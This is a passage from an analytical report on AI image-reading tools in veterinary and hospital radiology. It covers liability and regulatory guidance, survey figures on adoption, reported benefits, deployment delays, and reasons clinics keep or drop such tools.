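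These documents concern professional discipline, and a court could divide the blame differently. The ACVR and its European counterpart consider it unsettled who is legally responsible for AI decisions, but they expect vets to bear at least some of the responsibility. Cohen and Gordon's scheme shifts liability to the AI at high levels of automation. A clinic would be unwise to rely on that, because a board can discipline a vet but not a software company.

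The boards' association rates AI radiology as medium risk if a vet reviews the result and high risk if nobody does. In the second case, a board might treat using the software as unlicensed practice. A vet who stops looking at the X-rays that the AI reads as normal could therefore be putting their licence at risk, as well as their patients.

The AAVSB also advises vets to avoid AI devices whose makers do not readily provide performance data. By the standard of Brundage's audit, this advice would rule out 12 of the 19 imaging products, unless their makers supplied the data on request. The association acknowledges that veterinary vendors do not usually report these data.

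Its advice on consent is just as hard to follow. Whenever AI plays a part in a clinical decision, it advises the vet to get the owner's written consent and offer an alternative that involves only people. The vet should also explain how the developer trained the software, on what data, and what its known limitations are. No imaging vendor in the audit publicly described the animals in its training data, so most vets could not give a full explanation. If the conversation took three minutes for each of 50 examinations a month, and a vet's time cost $2 a minute, it would cost the clinic $300 a month, which is more than Vetology's subscription.

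The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), the British regulator, suggests a more flexible approach. Its *Veterinary AI framework* (2026) recommends sorting tools into low, moderate and high risk and asking for more disclosure and oversight as the risk rises. Software that influences a diagnosis would need more documentation than software that performs a simple administrative task.

Good records are a vet's best protection under any of these rules. The American boards expect vets to be able to justify why they agreed or disagreed with an AI read, so a short note in the patient's file is worthwhile. The results of the clinic's own tests are also worth keeping, because mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the software was wrong. The boards' association also foresees AI use becoming so common that a vet who does not consult it may fall below the standard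 of care.

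## Why practices adopt, keep or drop the tools

AI seems to have become common in veterinary practice. In July and August 2026, 83.7% of 1,730 veterinary staff in the United States and Canada reported using some kind of AI in practice, up from 39.2% in 2024, according to Digitail's *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026). Writing clinical notes was by far the most common use, and fewer respondents used AI to interpret X-rays. Respondents were also less satisfied with AI that interprets images and samples than with AI that writes text.

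### How many practices use AI to read images

Digitail sells software to veterinary practices, and its choice of respondents may have raised the figure. Today's Veterinary Business reports that the 3,968 responses to the 2024 survey came from members of the American Animal Hospital Association and from Digitail's own clients, who are probably more comfortable than most with new software. MyChesCo's *Instinct Science Surveys Show AI Adoption, Staffing Strains in Vet Care* reports a much lower figure of 48% for general practices using AI in some way, from another company's 2026 survey.

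Part of the gap may come from counting staff instead of clinics. Suppose one clinic with 20 staff uses AI and two clinics with five staff each do not. AI use would be 67% in a survey of every employee but 33% in a survey of clinics.

In the 2024 survey, imaging and record-keeping tied as the most common uses of AI, according to AAHA. *The adoption paradox for veterinary professionals in China* (Li and Lai, 2026) puts each at 39%. If that is a share of the respondents who used AI, roughly 15% of all respondents used it for imaging.

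Even that 15% may include people on a free trial. In 2026, practices that used AI spent an estimated $417 a month on it, across about three kinds of use on average. Vetology's $200 subscription would take nearly half of that, so many of these practices probably do not pay for unlimited AI reads.

Figures for hospital radiology are firmer because the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which began in September 2025, has answers from the head of every radiology department in the UK's health service. It found that 75% of departments used AI for some purpose, up from 69% in 2024 according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In the 2025 census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. A department counts even if it uses one tool for one type of scan, so the share of images read with AI may be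 different.

*Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023) reports survey answers from 33 of the country's 69 hospital organisations in spring 2022. Of those 33, 23 (70%) used certified AI products. The national share could have been anywhere from 33%, if none of the other 36 used AI, to 86%, if all of them did. It was probably below 70%, because hospitals without AI tended to stop answering after the first year.

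American figures are harder to compare over time. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* describes a spring 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology. It drew 1,861 responses, and about a third of respondents said they used AI in their practice. Ridley counts 493 users, only 26% of 1,861, so the published percentage probably leaves out people who skipped the question. Some respondents may also have counted older computer-aided detection for mammograms as AI.

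Five years later, about 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work, according to Issue Number One. Adoption may still have grown, because "routine" use is a stricter test and the 2020 figure may have included the older software. Adoption also varies by specialty. In a survey of 215 breast radiologists published in August 2026, 47% had AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

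Opinions of the tools' accuracy remain mixed. In the American College of Radiology's 2020 survey, 94% of AI users said that AI performed inconsistently, although most were satisfied overall. In the college's 2024 survey, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said that the tools' overall accuracy met their expectations.

### When "using AI" means asking a chatbot

In China, 71% of 455 veterinary professionals told Li and Lai in mid-2025 that they had used AI at work. Most of them meant chatbots. DeepSeek was the most common tool, used by 67.5%, while only 20.2% used platforms made for vets, such as MiniVet.

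About a quarter of the Chinese respondents chose "imaging and radiology" from a list of AI tools and fields they had "known or used". That could include people who had only heard of X-ray software, so the share who had used it is probably lower, and the share who had paid for it is probably even lower.

Respondents in China most often named accuracy as a barrier (54.3%), followed by lack of training (49.5%) and too few suitable tools (36.0%). Only 20.4% named cost, compared with 42.6% in the 2024 North American survey. Chatbots cost little or nothing to try, which may explain some of the difference. The samples also differed, with veterinarians making up 82% of the Chinese respondents and 24% of the North Americans.

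Estimates of AI use can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Perceptions of AI in veterinary medicine* (Elsohaby, Wong and Barrs, 2026) reports a survey of 79 people in Hong Kong, conducted between December 2023 and March 2024. Seventy per cent had used AI for veterinary tasks, mostly ChatGPT for jobs such as checking grammar and searching the literature. However, most respondents were students or university staff, and ten of the 15 practising veterinarians had never used AI for veterinary tasks.

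Fourteen of those 15 veterinarians were concerned about being held responsible for harm caused by AI. Across the whole sample, 76% worried that AI systems were inflexible and 71% worried that the systems would make clinical errors. The survey included few practising vets and its answers are nearly three years old, so it is better evidence of these worries than of current use.

### What adopters hope for

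Hospitals have often bought AI because of the benefits they expected from it. Strohm, Hehakaya and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology*, interviewed 24 people in 2019, most of them at seven Dutch hospitals. Eighteen expected better diagnosis and 17 expected practical gains such as saved time, although there was little evidence for either.

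A single enthusiast can do a lot to get a tool adopted. Strohm and colleagues describe "local champions", radiologists who win over sceptical colleagues by giving talks and installing trial versions. SIIM (2026), a society for imaging informatics, surveyed 93 American hospital imaging administrators in 2025, and 79% named imaging directors as the main champions of AI purchases. Veterinary practices often choose more casually. About half of Digitail's respondents said their practice had compared a couple of products, asked other vets or taken whatever came bundled with something else.

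Vets who like AI reads often value them as a second look. Petty had read X-rays for more than 40 years when he reviewed SignalPET's software in *Next-Gen Diagnostics* in 2022. He had concentrated on one dog's painful hips and pelvis and overlooked fluid in a knee joint, which the software flagged. The knee was not painful, so the finding may not have changed the dog's treatment, but it shows how software can help a hurried vet who looks only where the problem seems to be.

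The same software mislabeled a piece of stool as a bladder stone on a dog's X-ray. Petty caught the error by comparing that X-ray with a second one, taken from another angle, which showed that the bright spot was nowhere near the bladder. A vet who accepted the software's read could have ordered an unnecessary ultrasound scan. Petty hoped the software would one day compare the views itself. He also warned that it would be easy to become complacent and stop looking for problems the software does not check for.

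Another common hope is that AI will support less experienced staff. Li and Lai argue that AI appeals to Chinese vets partly because their training varies widely and specialists are harder to reach, but that these conditions also make it more dangerous to accept AI readings uncritically. In a survey of users of brain-bleed software, discussed below, 33% of general radiologists and 22% of brain-imaging specialists wanted to keep it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

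Some practices, like the Vetology customer that valued written reports, also want something to show the pet owner. In Digitail's survey, 32% of respondents said AI had improved client retention or satisfaction, but that figure also covers messaging and marketing tools, so it is weak evidence that AI image reading has this effect.

### What users say they get

The British census suggests that few radiology departments save much work with AI. The table shows how many departments used AI for each purpose and how many of those said it had reduced their workload.

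| Use of AI | Departments using it | Users who say it cut their workload |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to interpret images | 58% | 13% |
| Putting urgent images first | 26% | 23% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% |

Among departments that used AI to interpret images, slightly more said it increased their workload (15%) than reduced it (13%). One radiologist wrote that the software "slows down my acute stroke reporting as I have to check the AI". Results were better for report drafting, as they were in the Chicago hospitals that timed it. But the census appears to cover only about 160 departments, so the 24% figure for report drafting comes from roughly four departments out of 18.

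Departments were more likely to report a productivity gain from other changes than from AI. Of those that introduced AI in 2025, 28% said it had made them more productive and 11% said it had made them less so, while 70% of those that had added administrative support or shared work differently among staff reported a gain. Some of the AI tools were new and may not have had time to help. The college campaigns for more radiologists, so it has an interest in showing that software cannot replace them, although the answers came from department heads.

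An earlier European survey found much the same. In 2022, 690 radiologists responded, of whom 185 had used AI for diagnosis, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI* reports that 22.7% had seen a significant fall in their workload and 69.8% had not.

Some groups report better results. Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a network of 20 centres that used AI on nearly 400,000 examinations over four years. The time to return a result fell by 16% for knee MRI scans and 33% for X-rays of injuries. These figures include time waiting in a queue, and other changes at the centres could have contributed, so they do not show how much work AI saved radiologists.

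Users can also disagree sharply about how useful the tools are. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian surveys, describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy. About 36% used AI daily. Among users, 30% called it decisive and 27% ineffective.

In the 2026 survey, which asked users and non-users of AI about the same benefits, breast radiologists who do not use it expected more from it than users reported.

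| Benefit | Non-users who expect it | Users who report it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women recalled | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The figures suggest that some future buyers will be disappointed. They do not show that users became disappointed, because the users and non-users were different people. Non-users most often expected fewer recalls, but recalls did not fall in the Swedish MASAI trial. A clinic that buys the software to reduce recalls might drop it even if it finds more cancers.

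### Delays before the first patient

A hospital can wait a long time before it learns whether a tool helps. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) examines a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest images to 66 hospital trusts in England. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). Tanner's *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (2025) reports that 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients 18 months after the contracts should have been complete.

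Healthcare in Europe lists the main obstacles as overworked staff, old computer systems that differed between hospitals, and scepticism about AI. National leadership and local networks that shared their experience made installation easier. The 23 trusts were slow to install the software but had not rejected it, so their delay is not evidence of dissatisfaction with the reads.

Respondents often name cost and computer systems as obstacles. Of the 33 Dutch respondents in 2022, 15 mentioned cost or lack of budget and 14 mentioned computer problems. In the November 2025 poll by Black Book Research, 47% named integration with existing systems and workflow as a barrier to wider use, 35% named price and 28% named a lack of support from radiologists. Cost was the top barrier for the American imaging administrators and the breast radiologists.

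### A stroke tool dropped after a year

Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has published an unusually full account of why it stopped using an imaging product. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-year trial of the product, StrokeViewer, in 2021. Like Viz.ai's software in the Houston trial, StrokeViewer looked for blocked large arteries on CT scans of patients with a suspected stroke.

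Across 491 examinations, StrokeViewer detected 56 of 81 blockages and raised 36 false alarms. It detected 31 of 34 in the first section of the middle cerebral artery but only 19 of 38 in the second, where radiologists also have more trouble seeing them. Overall, it missed 31% of blockages, while earlier studies estimated that radiologists miss 6% to 20%.

The software could still have helped by finding blockages that the radiologists overlooked. Suppose Radboud's radiologists would have missed eight of the 81 blockages, all in the second section of the artery. If the software had found half of those, it would have added four diagnoses in a year, and the radiologists would have had to check 36 false alarms. Many stroke doctors would accept that many false alarms for four more diagnoses. But the team did not measure how often the software found a blockage that a radiologist had missed, so nobody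 knows whether the hospital gave up such a benefit.

The hospital's setup of the software probably discouraged people from using it. Radiologists received an email when a result was ready and had to open it in a web browser. The hospital chose not to send results to the archive where radiologists view their images. It also did not adopt the phone alerts that became available halfway through the year, whereas in Houston the software alerted the stroke team by phone.

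Use declined over the year, and the radiologists' confidence in spotting blockages stayed at 7.9 out of 10. In December, they rated how much they would miss the tool at an average of 3.8 out of 10. Trainees and qualified radiologists gave similar scores, so less experienced doctors did not seem to value it more. Some users may also have expected too much, because the software did not check the arteries at the back of the brain.

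Even so, of the 17 staff who answered the last survey, seven wanted to keep the tool, five did not, three were neutral and two wanted it only for research or for sharing images. The department gave four reasons for stopping: limited sensitivity, uneven use, the survey results, and a cost that nobody reimbursed. It remained open to using a better product in future.

In the 2022 Dutch national survey, six departments had stopped using a total of seven products, while 68 installations were still running. The reasons given were lack of budget or disappointing experiences, but the published results don't name the products or show how many were dropped for each reason. One of the seven may be StrokeViewer, because Radboud's trial of it ended shortly before the survey.

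### False alarms, wasted time and rival products

Apart from Radboud, most of the evidence on why people give up on AI comes from complaints, interviews and accounts of pilots. False alarms are the best-documented complaint. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to CINA, a program that marks suspected brain bleeds on CT scans.

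| Statement | Radiologists who agree |
|---|---|
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI shortens my reading time | 10.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

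Only two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it disagreed with them, and it can correct a mistake only if it sometimes changes a radiologist's mind. Some may still have looked at the image again, which could explain why a third thought the software protected them from missing a bleed. In the comments, radiologists complained about false alarms from harmless calcium deposits and about results that arrived after they had dictated the report. One wrote, "Please remove AI completely." The software was still in use when they made these complaints.

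Even a tool with high measured accuracy can give radiologists more false alarms than correct ones. *Emergency Teleradiology* describes a teleradiology group that built its own program to detect brain bleeds, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 85.3%. If five of every 100 patients had a bleed, the program would raise about five correct alerts and 14 false ones. The group found the false alerts "irksome and distracting" and judged them too frequent for direct clinical use. It has since revised the program several times and reports better results.

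A serious miss could also end a clinic's trust in a product. A vet would remember a case like the river stone that several veterinary services failed to identify. Four of the teleradiologists mentioned missed bleeds in their comments, and Radboud listed missed blockages among its reasons. But none of these accounts describes a cancellation caused by a single missed case.

Doubts about accuracy can also remove the time saving. Ten of the people Strohm and colleagues interviewed described AI tools as inconsistent, and the researchers report that doubts about quality and safety led some radiologists to abandon tools or never adopt them. Many of the interviews concerned BoneXpert, which estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Radiologists liked how smoothly it fitted into their image archive. But in three hospitals, the doctors who requested the X-rays did not trust the result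 and repeated every estimate by hand, so the hospitals still paid for manual readings even if the software saved the radiologists time.

Poor fit with existing software becomes a bigger problem as a hospital buys more AI tools. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist whose first tool puts its findings in the image archive, whose second has its own worklist and whose third needs a separate login. The article relies on Lior Eshel, whose company sells a platform to connect such tools, so he has a reason to stress the problem. Independent evidence of poor fit comes from the German PRAIM study, in which radiologists switched out of the AI viewer for difficult mammograms because their usual software had better tools.

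A hospital can also choose a product it already has over a separate one. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* lists no imaging product among the tools that hospitals gave up. The closest case is Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, which moved away from separate AI pilots that were unproven in daily work or that its records supplier, Epic, was likely to duplicate. The article does not specify whether any of those pilots involved images. A clinic would also have to stop using a tool if the vendor closed, but none of the accounts here involves a closure.

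### Who answers and who stays silent

There is too little evidence on dropped tools to estimate a cancellation rate or to rank the reasons by how often they appear. Radboud's account is detailed but covers one product in one hospital. The Dutch survey does not name its seven dropped products or give the reasons for each. Digitail's published findings include no count of veterinary practices that cancelled an AI product.

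People who volunteer their views can make AI look better than it is. The Dutch survey relied on one contact per hospital, usually an early adopter who led its AI projects. Sixty per cent of those whose departments used AI said it had improved health, in some cases while also saving money, but few hospitals had measured this. Vendors' testimonials are more biased, because the company chooses which customers to quote.

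Voluntary surveys can also attract people with a grievance. A radiologist who has just dismissed five false alarms has more reason to answer a survey than one who barely notices the software. When few people reply, a small group with strong views can change the result. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026) describes a survey of 2,264 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, of whom only 162 (7.2%) replied.

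In Digitail's survey, respondents whose practices managed AI most deliberately reported six times as many benefits as those whose practices managed it least. Planning may help practices get more from AI, as Digitail concludes, but the same people rated both the management and the benefits, and someone who likes AI may rate both generously. Practices may also put more effort into managing tools that have already proved useful.

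Even honest users can misjudge a tool. The Radboud team cites an earlier study in which radiologists saw no added value in software that marked lung nodules, although they found more nodules with it. A practice that asks only whether its staff like the software could cancel a tool that was helping its patients. It could also keep a product because staff remember the one joint effusion it caught and don't know about the obstructions it missed.
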